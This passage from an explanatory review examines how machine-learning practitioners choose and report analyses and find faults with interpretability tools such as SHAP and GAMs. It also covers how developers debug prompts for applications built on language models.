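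A few small decisions can produce a large number of possible analyses. Nine decisions with two options each allow 2⁹ = 512, and with three options each they allow 19,683. One participant's fairly simple experiment had nine decision points and more than 5,000 possible routes to the final result. The median number of routes across the nine scientists was 1,632. None of them had tried more than a small part of these, and they had not noticed some of the decisions. In those cases they had taken the only option they thought of, often when preparing the data, and recognised it as a choice only when prompted by the checklist or the interviewer. Without such prompting, participants can't give an interviewer reasons for these decisions, because they don't know they made them.

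The scientists gave reasons for 190 choices. They based 62 on earlier studies, standard practice or what they had learned in their field, and 48 on methodological arguments, such as whether a test suited the data. They attributed another 39 to the limits of the data and 23 to the limits of their own expertise. One participant started with a common statistical test "because it's standard", although the data violated one of its assumptions. Another chose a method because the alternatives were hard to write up. Authors could easily state reasons like these in a paper, but they have little incentive to do so.

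Liu and colleagues could tell why a scientist had run more than one version of an analysis in 44 cases, and in 20 of them the scientist was looking for a desired result. Some were openly exploring the data, which is legitimate, but others later presented their findings as tests of a hypothesis chosen in advance. One participant ran four versions of the same test, with and without age and with and without gender. If there is no real effect, one test still has a 5% chance of producing a significant result. The chance that at least one of four does so is between 5% and 20%, depending on how closely the tests are related. Readers who see only the successful version have no reason to suspect that the risk was above 5%.

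Scientists also left analyses out for more innocent reasons. Liu and colleagues counted 52 cases of omission:

| Reason for leaving an analysis out | Cases |
|---|---|
| The scientist considered the method incorrect | 16 |
| Colleagues, reviewers, page limits or ease of reading | 16 |
| The result was unwanted or uninteresting | 15 |
| The result was similar to the one reported | 5 |

The first row is hard to interpret because in some cases the researchers couldn't tell whether the scientist had rejected the method before or after seeing its result. The same problem can arise in machine learning. An engineer who discards a set of validation emails as unrepresentative may be right, but her argument is less convincing if she thought of it only after the model scored badly on them. By the time of an interview, she may not remember whether she thought of it before or after seeing the score.

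Practitioners can leave out useful information without being dishonest. One scientist set a loose filter for poor-quality data because more data seemed better, and discovered two years later that it had produced anomalous results. A paper that reports only the stricter filter gives the correct method, but readers won't learn that the loose filter caused problems and may try it themselves.

One talkative participant could contribute many cases to these counts, and the scripts did not always preserve the full history. Liu and colleagues also point out that participants gave all their explanations after the event.

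### What six months of fieldwork can catch

Researchers can get around this problem by being there when people decide. Samir Passi worked for six months in 2017 as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company, which had agreed to let him study it as well. *Trust in Data Science* (Passi and Jackson, 2018) draws on more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of his field notes. It describes two projects in detail, using invented names for the people and companies.

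In one project, two data scientists tried to predict which customers of a subsidiary would cancel their subscriptions. About 20% of the customers flagged by one model went on to cancel, and about 30% of those flagged by the other. These results disappointed the director of data science. The scores did not improve, but the team came to view them more favourably, arguing that people cancel for reasons no dataset contains and that a few correct predictions were better than none. The team also stopped labelling customers as likely or unlikely to cancel and instead gave the business a list ranked by risk. The director said openly that this would draw attention away from the 30% figure.

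The team may have had a good case for changing the standard by which it judged the result. If 5% of all customers cancel, a list on which 30% cancel contains about six times as many cancellations as a random list of the same length. But a log of training runs would contain the same score before and after the change.

The subsidiary's business analysts saw the results at an hour-long meeting in June and called them useful within minutes. Somebody mentioned the models' performance once, and nobody looked at any individual customer accounts. A list of the models' most important features persuaded the analysts, and it matched what they already believed about their customers. When one analyst asked why a feature he considered important was missing from the top ten, the project manager replied that the business might already be giving it so much attention that it no longer predicted cancellations.

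That could be true, but nobody at the meeting proposed a way to find out. If a familiar feature counts as support for the model and a missing one counts as a discovery, the list can hardly count against the model.

In an interview in October, the analyst who had asked the question said he had expected 80% or 90% accuracy and that the actual figure had shattered his expectations. Someone who met him only then would probably have concluded that he judged the models by their accuracy. But in June, Passi had heard him call the results useful for a different reason. He could have been disappointed by the score and still found the list useful, so he wasn't necessarily misremembering. A single interview, though, would have captured only one of these reactions.

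In the other project, a data scientist was predicting which people with poor credit would get a car loan. He noticed that more than 50,000 applicants earned over $5,000 a month, assumed this was an error, and wanted to fix it first. The director and the chief technology officer stopped him, explaining that someone with a good salary can still have debts or a past bankruptcy. The discussion prevented a bad experiment, but the files would contain no trace of it because the data weren't changed.

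The same data scientist later had to predict whether an applicant's credit score was above 500. Some of the data gave only a range of 476 to 525, and he couldn't tell on which side of the line those applicants fell. After several failed attempts to deal with them, he deleted them all. Of the applicants that his model then labelled "above 500", 76% really were. The figure says nothing about the borderline cases, which are probably the hardest. Suppose that in use a fifth of the applicants with that label come from the deleted range, and that the model is right about only half of them. The share of correct labels would then be

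$$0.8 \times 76\% + 0.2 \times 50\% \approx 71\%$$

A reader of the final code could see the deletion but would not know about the failed attempts or that the data scientist considered the solution imperfect. Passi and Jackson found that the company emphasized documenting code but recorded much less about how people prepared data and chose models and features. They tried to change this by starting detailed records of decisions.

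Fieldwork also misses things. Colleagues came to see Passi as a data scientist, so they were surprised when he asked them to explain everyday work. Business staff avoided criticising his team in front of him, and he had to remind them that he was also a researcher. He studied a single company and took part in its work, so another observer might have noticed different things. Six months of one person's work also produces only a few detailed cases, which is presumably why most researchers interview people instead.

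### Can people report their own reasons?

Even an honest practitioner with an excellent memory may be wrong about why she chose an experiment. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made this argument about people in general in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers examined four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and picked the best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right much more often than the one on the far left. None mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly all denied that it could have affected their choice.

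Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no access to the mental processes behind their choices. When asked for a reason, they give one that seems plausible, much as an outsider would. The answer is right only when the plausible reason happens to be the real one. In the email example, the engineer might say that she corrected the labels because they looked unreliable, but she may have looked at them only because a colleague had complained about labels over lunch the day before.

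K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that the reliability of a report depends on what the researcher asks for and when. People can say their thoughts aloud during a task without much effect on how they do it, apart from slowing down. If a researcher asks them afterwards why they did something, they have to remember their thoughts and may fill in gaps by guessing. On this view, an engineer's remarks about the labels as she scrolls through emails are better evidence of what she noticed than her answers in an interview six months later.

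The two positions are largely compatible. Nisbett and Wilson mainly doubt reports about causes, while Ericsson and Simon defend reports about what a person has in mind at the moment. The stockings are also an extreme case, because there was no real difference between them to report. Engineers often discuss an expensive experiment with colleagues before running it, and an argument that persuaded a team is more likely to be part of the real reason than an explanation a shopper thinks of on the spot.

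Thinking aloud works least well for the quick, practised judgments that practitioners call intuition. Ericsson and Simon accept that a person who has done something many times may do it without any intermediate thoughts to report. An expert who glances at a plot of the loss and suspects a problem with how the data was shuffled may be able to say only that the plot looks wrong.

The debate also affects how much weight to give the debugging interviews. Balayn and colleagues' participants spoke while looking at the failing model's results, so their comments are fairly good evidence of what they noticed. Shankar and colleagues' engineers spoke from memory. Their accounts are probably reliable about memorable facts, such as which variables someone had swapped, but less reliable about what first made anyone suspicious.

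### When belief and measurement disagree

Practitioners also report how well their methods work, and researchers can sometimes check such claims directly. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, did this for AI programming tools in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI tools, so the two sets should have been about equally difficult.

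Before they started, the developers predicted that AI would reduce the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that AI had reduced it by 20%. In fact, AI had increased it by an average of 19%. Doing the tasks had brought their estimate only 4 percentage points closer to the measured result, leaving it off by 39 points.

The estimate afterwards was so close to the prediction that the developers may have relied more on their general opinion of AI tools than on what happened during the tasks. That would fit Nisbett and Wilson's argument, although the trial was not designed to test it. The estimate was also difficult to make, because each developer did a given task only once, with or without AI, and had to imagine how long it would have taken the other way.

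The 19% figure applies to tools from early 2025, not current ones. METR started a follow-up later that year and said in February 2026 that AI was by then probably making developers faster. It called the new data weak evidence because many developers did not want to take part if they had to do some of their work without AI.

The gap between belief and measurement is a reason for caution about similar claims in the interviews with machine-learning practitioners. The engineer felt more productive working on one idea for a week, and the scientists believed that tuning by hand saved computing time. Both claims depend on what would have happened otherwise, which nobody measured. They may be true, but the developers in METR's trial were also experienced, and they were wrong about whether their tools had made them faster or slower.

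## Do interpretability tools help practitioners find faults?

An interpretability tool shows how a model's features affect its predictions, so a practitioner with a good one might not have to guess at the cause of a fault. For example, if she could see that her complaint model relied mainly on the folder name, she would find the data leakage before release. Researchers have tested whether these tools reveal faults, and whether people who are given the tools and a faulty model find them.

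### Curves and credit

Some models are simple enough to inspect directly. A generalized additive model, or GAM, has a separate curve for each feature and adds up the values it reads off them:

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

Here β₀ is the starting value for every case, and *f*₁ is the curve for the first feature. When there are two categories, the score is usually the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of one category's probability to the other's. Suppose the complaint model starts at −1.0. The sender of an email has complained three times before (+1.1), the email contains the word "refund" (+0.7), and it is 40 words long (+0.2). The score is 1.0, which corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + *e*⁻¹), or 73%, that the email is a complaint. The engineer can also plot the curve for past complaints to see what the model would add for any other number of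 them. Together, the plots for all the features show exactly how the model uses each one.

SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, works with models that are too complex to read in this way. It is a post hoc explanation, meaning an account of a trained model's prediction that a separate method produces afterwards. SHAP takes the difference between one prediction and the average prediction and divides it among the features. Suppose the average email has a 30% chance of being a complaint, and the model gives 80% for an email that mentions a refund and comes from a frequent complainer. With only the refund known, the model would give 50%, and with only the sender's history known, it would give 40%. The credit for each feature depends on which one comes first, so SHAP averages over the possible orders:

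| Order | Credit for "refund" | Credit for history |
|---|---|---|
| "Refund" first | 50 − 30 = 20 points | 80 − 50 = 30 points |
| History first | 80 − 40 = 40 points | 40 − 30 = 10 points |
| Average | 30 points | 20 points |

The two averages add up to 50 points, the full difference between 30% and 80%. With seven features, an exact calculation needs the model's output for 2⁷ = 128 combinations of known and unknown features. With 40 features it would need more than a trillion, so the software approximates the values or uses shortcuts that work for a particular type of model.

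Both tools describe what a model has learned, which may be wrong. If the labels are bad, an accurate explanation will show how the model reproduces them, and the practitioner still has to notice that something looks odd.

### What eleven data scientists noticed

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested whether practitioners notice faults. They first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company for about 40 minutes each and identified six common problems, five of which involved data. They then built all six problems into an exercise for a contextual inquiry with 11 other people, whose jobs ranged from intern to machine-learning researcher.

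The exercise used public data from the 1994 US census and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant received a printed tutorial and a Jupyter notebook with the data, the trained model and one tool. Six people had a GAM, and the other five had SHAP, which explained a model made of many decision trees. Both models were right about 90% of the time. After exploring freely, participants answered ten questions, six of which directed their attention to the problems.

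| Problem | How it appeared in the exercise | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | For 10% of high earners, the researchers changed the age to 38, the average | 4 of 11 |
| Redundant features | The data gave each person's education twice, in different forms | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | The researchers grouped weekly working hours into four wide bands | 3 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Federal employees appeared under three different names | 1 of 11 |
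| Outdated data | A question asked whether the 1994 model would work well today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few examples | A question asked how to improve the model using only 20 of its mistakes | 8 of 11 |

The last two rows had the highest scores, but their questions nearly stated the problem. In the other four rows, participants had to find a fault in the data and did so in only 11 of 44 chances (25%). The marking was generous, since Kaur and colleagues gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion, or for saying more tests were needed.

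The altered ages show how a fault in the data affects a plot. Suppose that 2,500 of 10,000 people are high earners, including 80 of the 250 people aged 38 (32%). Changing the ages of 250 high earners to 38 adds about 240 people to that group, since a few were 38 already. About 320 of the 490 people recorded as 38 are then high earners, or 65%. The model learns that people of 38 are much more likely to be high earners than people of 37 or 39, so the plot for age has a sharp spike at 38. Practitioners often fill in missing ages with the average, so a similar spike could appear in practice if high earners left the question blank more often than others.

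The tools showed this spike correctly, but several participants explained it away. One said that age 38 had the largest positive influence on income, then added, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran some tests on the data, found that the results matched SHAP's for age, and concluded, "All's good!" The tests showed that SHAP had described the pattern accurately, but they used the same altered data, so they could not show whether the ages were right.

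The redundant education columns are harder to spot because they make a plot look less unusual. Suppose education has an importance of 0.6 and age 0.4. If two versions of education split that importance equally, each gets 0.3, and age appears to matter most. A practitioner who keeps only the top feature would then drop education, the most useful information in the data.

Participants rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7 on average, although they had found few of the faults. Some trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available. One said they did not fully understand what SHAP values were but assumed the tool showed them for a reason. Two others used their tool too little because its explanations were less clear or complete than they had expected. One of them grew sceptical of SHAP after struggling to fully understand how it calculated its scores.

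The study had only 11 participants, so the exact rates mean little. It had no group without a tool, so it cannot show whether the tools helped. People with only the data might have found even fewer faults. The study does show that practitioners often miss a fault even when a tool displays it clearly and they are asked about the feature involved.

### Readers of scrambled explanations

Kaur and colleagues followed this with an online survey that used the same data and models. They received 253 responses and kept 197 after removing those with gibberish or repeated text. Each respondent saw plots from one randomly chosen tool. For about half of them, the researchers had rearranged the feature names in the main charts so that the least important features appeared most important.

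People who saw the scrambled charts were less confident that the model was reasonable. But they were about as willing to deploy it as people who saw the real charts, and no more likely to voice a suspicion about the data, the model or the tool. Across all the groups, about two-thirds of respondents gave the model a high rating for deployment. Some may have ignored the charts and relied on the model's accuracy. If so, the tool wasn't helping them, even though the scrambled charts didn't mislead them.

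Others made up stories to fit what they saw. One respondent, looking at real SHAP plots, approved of a model that predicted higher incomes for widowed people, reasoning that they are more likely to inherit assets. Another, looking at scrambled plots, described a white, married college graduate in full-time work and found the model's prediction of a high income sensible. A plausible story can connect almost any feature of a person's life to income, so being able to think of one is poor evidence that the model is sound.

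Most respondents also could not explain what the plots showed. The researchers asked them to describe each plot's axes, one of which showed a score. For explanations of a single prediction, 5.6% described the score accurately and 54.6% did not understand it at all. For the other two types of plot, 1.9% described it accurately. Many thought the score was the model's prediction or the person's actual income category. These percentages can't refer to all 197 respondents, since no whole number of people out of 197 rounds to 1.9%, so the researchers may have left out some answers.

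More experienced respondents read the plots more accurately and were more sceptical of the model. The correlations between experience and confidence were only −0.17 and −0.27, so experience accounted for about 3% and 7% of the variation in confidence, though Kaur and colleagues call the link strong. But one respondent with two months' experience was worried by the spike in the late thirties, while another with four years' experience saw no warning signs in scrambled charts.

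### Explanations as work between people

In both of these studies, people examined a model alone. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) found that in companies, people usually do this together. The researchers interviewed 22 people, most of them data scientists, from 20 companies, for an average of 52 minutes. They started with their own contacts and looked for people who had dealt with interpretability problems, so the sample probably had more experience with these tools than most practitioners.

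Hong and colleagues describe three roles, and one person can hold more than one. Model builders design and test the model. Model breakers, such as doctors, business analysts, product managers and lawyers, know enough about the subject to see where the model goes wrong, even if they know little about machine learning. Model consumers use the predictions, such as a bank employee who has to tell a customer why the bank refused a loan.

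This division of work may explain the poor results in the census exercise. A tool can show a builder that a model relies on a certain feature, but the builder may need a breaker to recognise that this makes no sense. One interviewee, a senior data scientist in healthcare, said that talking to other people sometimes revealed that a feature was "not properly coded". A breaker might have recognised the three names for federal employees immediately, but Kaur and colleagues' participants had nobody to ask.

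One builder, a consultant, found that the features ranked most important were usually banal, and that he started to learn something at the fifth or sixth. Many builders had tried SHAP and LIME, and they generally felt uneasy about both. LIME explains a prediction by making many altered copies of the case and fitting a simple model to the results. A data scientist in banking found that its answers varied greatly with the random seed, a number that determines which altered copies it makes. SHAP gave him consistent results, but he still regarded them only as estimates. Running a tool twice is an easy way to check its consistency, but it doesn't show that the answer is right, since a tool can repeat the same mistake.

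Once a model was in use, explaining its predictions could be a small part of finding a fault. One interviewee said the "grueling part" was working out whether a problem came from the model or the surrounding software, and then getting the right people to fix it. In one case, a data scientist had told an engineer to reuse the settings from the previous model, and a plot of the new model's features would be unlikely to reveal that somebody had used the wrong settings.

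Interviewees also used explanations to win trust, and many said persuading others often came before satisfying themselves. This can make faults harder to find. A builder who wants approval has a reason to show the chart that looks most sensible, and a breaker who sees only that chart has less chance to object. Passi and Jackson saw business analysts accept a model within minutes because its list of important features matched their beliefs. One of Hong and colleagues' interviewees, who studied how people use software, worried that colleagues would trust a system simply because everyone around them seemed to.

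Another approach was to build the expectation into the model. The head of machine learning at an internet company forced the curve for a feature to go in one direction, so she could promise users that a higher school grade would never lower an applicant's score. Users could understand this promise without reading a plot. If the constraint made the model much less accurate, she knew that either her expectation was wrong or something else needed investigating, but she said she lacked good tools for finding out which.

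These findings all come from self-reports, and Hong and colleagues interviewed few breakers or consumers. They did not count how many faults anyone found. Their study shows that practitioners use explanations for several purposes, only one of which is finding faults.

A later study, *From Discovery to Adoption* (Ashtari, Mullins and colleagues, 2023), suggests that practitioners have nearly the same problems whatever their task. The researchers studied how 18 practitioners who worked with text at a large technology company discovered interpretability methods and came to use them. The practitioners struggled to turn a worry about a model into a question that a method could answer, they depended on other people to investigate it, and the teams they worked with had no standard practice. The researchers then showed early designs for new tools to seven practitioners. They concluded that even self-described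 experts are "perpetual intermediates" who would benefit from regular teaching while they work.

### What people do when explanations disagree

A practitioner who doubts an explanation can try another method, but the two explanations may conflict. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used methods such as LIME and SHAP. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They minded when the methods gave different top features, ranked the same ones differently, or differed on whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction, but not when only the numbers differed, since the methods use different scales.

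Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into measurements. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top *k* features that two explanations have in common:

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{\text{number of features in both top-}k\text{ lists}}{k}$$

The researchers compared six methods on tables of data, news articles and photographs. One table described criminal defendants using only seven features, and the researchers compared each method's top five. Two lists of five out of seven must share at least three features, so the lowest possible agreement is 60%, and lists drawn at random would share 71% on average. A fairly high score on this table is therefore weak evidence that the methods agree. With news articles, where every word is a feature, most pairs of methods put the same word in the same position less than 10% of the time. With photographs, LIME and a version of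 SHAP ranked regions of a picture almost identically (a correlation of 0.90), but two methods that scored individual pixels had a correlation of only 0.001.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose a simple complaint model scores an email by adding 3 points for each past complaint and 1 point for each exclamation mark. The average email has two past complaints and one exclamation mark. The email being explained also has two past complaints, but it has five exclamation marks. A gradient method measures how much the score would change if a feature rose slightly, so it gives 3 for past complaints and 1 for exclamation marks. SHAP measures how much each feature moves this email's score away from the average, so it gives 0 for past complaints and 4 for the four extra exclamation marks. A practitioner who doesn't know what each method measures will see only that they rank the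 features in opposite orders.

Krishna and colleagues studied how people choose between conflicting explanations in an online study with 25 participants (24 elsewhere in the paper), about half of them academics. Each person saw five pairs of explanations of predictions about defendants. When people thought a pair disagreed, they said which explanation they would rely on and why. About a third of the reasons concerned the method's reputation, such as its theory or how recent it was. Another 23% of the reasons were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

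Another 32% of the reasons were that one explanation matched the participant's intuition better. This is a risky way to look for faults. If a model has learned something absurd, a correct explanation will look absurd, and a practitioner who prefers a sensible-looking one will discard the evidence. This habit may work well when the model is sound, so she could rely on it for years before it made her miss a fault.

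Fourteen participants had encountered disagreements between explanations in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, such as choosing a favourite method, and five had no way of deciding. Only two proposed measuring which explanation matched the model's behaviour more closely. Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of responses, or 12 of the 14 people, showed arbitrary rules or uncertainty.

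*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree more about them. Practitioners would then have less need to choose between conflicting explanations, but they would also lose a warning that an explanation may be wrong. Agreement between two methods is weaker evidence that either is right if the model was trained to make them agree.

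### Tests with a planted shortcut

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether an explanation would reveal a fault to an ideal reader, which neither Kaur's exercise nor Krishna's survey establishes. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, they planted shortcuts in image models. In one case, they took hand X-rays used to estimate the age of a child's bones and added a hospital tag to every training image from the youngest group. A model trained on these images learns to recognise the tag. The researchers also used a striped pattern and a blurred background as shortcuts, and repeated the tests with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

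The researchers first confirmed that each model had learned the shortcut. They took images that the model had not assigned to the youngest group, added the tag, and counted how many the model now assigned to that group. If 90 of 100 images switched, the model had a spurious score of 0.90. They called a model defective if it scored above 0.85 and normal if it scored below 0.10 for every shortcut.

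They then examined the explanations. Four of the methods were feature attributions, which for images are the same kind of saliency map that some of Balayn and colleagues' participants used to study room photographs. If the defective model relies only on the tag, the correct map highlights only the tag. The researchers measured how closely each method's map resembled the correct one, on a scale where two random pictures score almost 0 and identical ones score 1. They also used the same tagged images to make maps for the normal model, which ignored the tag.

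| Method | Hand X-rays, defective model | Hand X-rays, normal model | Dogs, defective model | Dogs, normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag whether or not the model relied on it. For the dog photographs, the defective and normal models had such similar scores that a practitioner could hardly tell them apart from a map, and with the simplest method the normal model scored higher. A practitioner who saw the tag highlighted could easily spend a week repairing a normal model. None of the four methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

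These results all depend on the practitioner having an image with the tag in it. If she doesn't suspect the tag, she may look only at ordinary images, which have no tag to highlight. Adebayo and colleagues simulated this by comparing maps of ordinary images from the defective and normal models, and concluded that the methods would not alert her. For hand X-rays, however, three of the four methods had similarities of 0.35 to 0.39, which they class as weak, so the maps did differ between the two models. But a practitioner normally has only one model, and she couldn't know that its maps were unusual without a normal model for comparison.

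*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to score explanation methods when the shortcut is unknown, and according to its subtitle, some of these methods may be effective. The disagreement probably depends partly on what counts as detection. A computer comparing thousands of explanations may detect a difference that is too subtle for a person looking at ten.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested two other types of method. One, TCAV, measures how much a model relies on a concept that the user defines with examples, such as "hospital tag". It gave fewer false alarms and could detect the tag and the stripes, but only if someone thought to test for them. The other lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. For a defective model, more of these images contain the shortcut, but the user still has to choose the right input image and know what to look for.

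The researchers then gave explanations to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned only some of them about possible shortcuts. The table shows the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Defective model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Defective model, warning |
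|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods worked for people without a warning, because none of those groups clearly rejected the defective model. Only the group given both a warning and TCAV did. Their conclusion is fair if the aim is to stop a bad release. But even without a warning, people with SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the defective model a point lower than the normal one, while people who saw only predictions rated the two the same. The explanations may therefore have made people slightly less sure of the defective model. A careful team could respond to a rating of 3 by investigating, but a team in a hurry could still release the model.

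An engineer who already suspects the tag also has a simpler option. She can paste it onto 100 images and count how many predictions change, as the researchers did to check their own models. This measures the model's reliance on the tag directly, without a map to interpret. Explanations would be most valuable for suggesting a cause that nobody had thought of, but they were weakest at this in these tests.

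### Are the tools at fault, or the training?

Defenders of these tools could blame the failures on poor training or badly designed plots, and the census studies give this some support. The altered ages were plainly visible in the plots, and some people did question them. Hardly anyone could say what the score on the axis meant, even with a tutorial, but a longer course could presumably fix that. Design seems to matter too, since survey respondents read GAM plots more accurately than SHAP plots and found them less tiring. However, the two tools explained different models and displayed different quantities, so design may not account for the whole difference.

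Reading the plots better did not make people much more suspicious, however. People with GAMs voiced doubts about the data or the model no more often than people with SHAP. Among all respondents, those who read the plots more accurately were slightly less willing to deploy the model. If Kaur and colleagues measured accuracy in percentage points, answering one more of the four test questions correctly was associated with a deployment rating about a quarter of a point lower, on a scale of 1 to 7. Training may therefore need to teach people to question a plot as well as read it, for instance by having them write down what they expect to see before they look.

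Practitioners' lack of training can't explain the results that involved no users. When a map highlights a tag that the model ignores, an expert sees the same highlight as a beginner. An expert would know which question each method answers, which could help with some of the disagreements that Krishna and colleagues measured. But to choose between two methods that are meant to answer the same question, she would also have to test them against the model's behaviour.

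A trial could distinguish between these explanations by training some practitioners thoroughly, then randomly assigning people to work with or without a tool on models with and without faults. It would measure the real faults found, the false alarms and the time spent. Adebayo and colleagues' study had several of these features, including a group that saw no model explanations, but many of its participants were beginners. Until someone runs such a trial with experienced people, the strongest evidence against the tools comes from work on saliency maps of images, and the strongest against their users from work on plots of a single table of census data.

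### Newer methods and language models

It is uncertain how far these results apply to large language models. A census record has about a dozen features, but a prompt may contain thousands of words, and the model predicts its answer one word at a time. SHAP could divide the credit for each predicted word among all the words before it, but few people could understand the result. Krishna and colleagues also found that explanation methods disagreed more about text than about tables. Many researchers have therefore turned to mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside a network instead of scoring its inputs.

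Research on how people use explanations of language systems is less developed than the methods for producing them. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* describes practitioners' views on whether these methods work as underexplored in both industry and academia. *Visualizing Interpretability* (2025) draws on a survey and interviews about how interpretability researchers work, and reports that existing visualization tools leave them with fragmented workflows. A survey can't show whether anyone missed a fault because they had to move between several programs. To find that out, researchers would have to plant a fault in a language model and see who finds it, as researchers did in an auditing exercise where teams searched a model for a hidden objective.

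## How do developers debug applications built on language models?

A company that once trained its own complaint model may now send each email to a commercial language model with a written instruction, or prompt, such as "Answer yes if this customer is complaining." The developer who writes the prompt did not train the model and normally can't see its training data or change its weights, the learned numbers inside it. If the model misses polite complaints, she can reword the prompt, add a few example emails with their correct answers to it, give the model a tool such as a customer database, or add a check that catches bad answers. She can't relabel old emails and retrain the model, as the engineer in the earlier examples could. The provider, the company that runs the model, may also replace it with a new version.

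Most teams now seem to build on language models without training them further. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. They studied agents, which are systems in which a language model uses tools to carry out a task in several steps. Fourteen of the 20 teams used models as supplied, explaining that training takes a lot of work and would have to be repeated whenever the underlying model changed. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 builders of programming agents between February and May 2026. They found that teams tried prompts first and moved on to training only if prompts weren't enough.

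Changing the prompt is sometimes not enough. In *A Systematic Approach for Large Language Models Debugging*, Shbita, Gentile and colleagues (2026) describe a small IBM model that turned plain-English questions into database queries. It got about 20% right, and better prompts raised this only to 27%. Training on 10,000 examples raised it to 50%, and mixing those examples with about a million others raised it to 60%. But on a different task, drawing diagrams from descriptions, adding examples to the prompt raised a similar model's score from 47 to 74. A developer who can only change the prompt may spend weeks on it before learning whether better prompts can help much with her task.

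### The prompt-debugging loop

Developers debug a prompt in a loop. They read a batch of outputs, sort the bad ones by type of failure, change the prompt to address one type, rerun the test cases, and look for failures the change introduced. Each round may take minutes, whereas retraining a model can take days, so it is easy to try changes without a clear idea of why they should work.

Liang, Lin and colleagues (2024) interviewed 20 developers for 45 minutes each about a prompt they had recently written (*Prompts Are Programs Too!*). The researchers chose prompts that work like programs, in that a developer writes the prompt once and the application then runs it on inputs the developer has never seen. Seventeen participants had the prompt open during the interview, so their accounts should be more reliable than accounts from memory alone.

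The 20 participants in Liang and colleagues' study couldn't predict what a prompt would do by reading it, as a programmer can with ordinary code. They had to run it and form a theory of the model from its answers, and 11 said they weren't always confident in their theories. Some of these theories contradicted each other. Nine participants added examples to their prompts to improve the results, while three thought examples made the model copy them too closely, though both groups could be right about their own tasks.

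Small changes to a prompt could have odd effects. One participant wanted simple explanations of code and told the model to write for a sixth grader who didn't understand programming. The explanations came out too long, so the participant added that sixth graders don't like reading, and the model wrote shorter ones.

When an output was wrong, participants had no equivalent of a debugger that stops a program at a chosen line. Six described what Liang and colleagues call shotgun debugging, trying random changes until one works. Eight said a change did not always fix the error, and three said a fix had introduced new errors. Five asked the model to explain its answer and found this helpful, but the explanation may not describe how the model reached the answer. It has the same weakness as the plausible stories people told about scrambled charts.

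Liang and colleagues expect prompts to become less fragile as models improve, but they think it will still be hard to tell which part of a prompt caused a fault. Their participants used models from 2024 or earlier, so prompts may already be less fragile for some tasks.

For *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2026) interviewed five practitioners in South Korea who were building applications such as banking chatbots and tools for summarising call-centre conversations. One had done nothing but adjust prompts for two months and said that "at some point we just had to settle." After most changes, the practitioners looked at a handful of outputs and relied on gut feeling. At one company, three developers spent an hour or two typing in about 100 queries and kept the prompt if the answers looked good. Careful human grading was so slow that another team did it only about once a month. The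 practitioners often kept their test cases as a list in a shared document.

Lee and Kahng held these interviews to guide the design of a tool for building test sets, and all four of their findings support a feature of that tool. Interviewers with a tool in mind may ask more about the problems it would solve. The study had five participants, so it shows that some teams work this way but not how many do.

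### Eight repairs and five new faults

Suppose the developer has 100 emails with correct labels, and her prompt gets 80 of them right. She reads the 20 failures and sees that nine are polite complaints, such as "I wonder if my parcel might have gone astray." She adds a sentence to the prompt: "A message can be a complaint even if the customer is polite." Then she runs the new prompt on all 100 emails.

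| Kind of email | Number | Right with old prompt | Right with new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite complaints | 12 | 3 | 11 |
| Angry complaints | 28 | 27 | 27 |
| Thank-you notes about a solved problem | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Everything else | 50 | 41 | 41 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 83 |

The new sentence corrects the results for eight polite complaints but causes errors on five thank-you notes, which mention a problem politely without complaining about it. If she had re-run only the 20 failures, she would have seen the eight corrections but not the five new errors.

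The total is weak evidence that the new prompt is better. Thirteen emails changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. If the two prompts were equally good, each of those changes could have gone either way, and the chance of at least eight improvements would be

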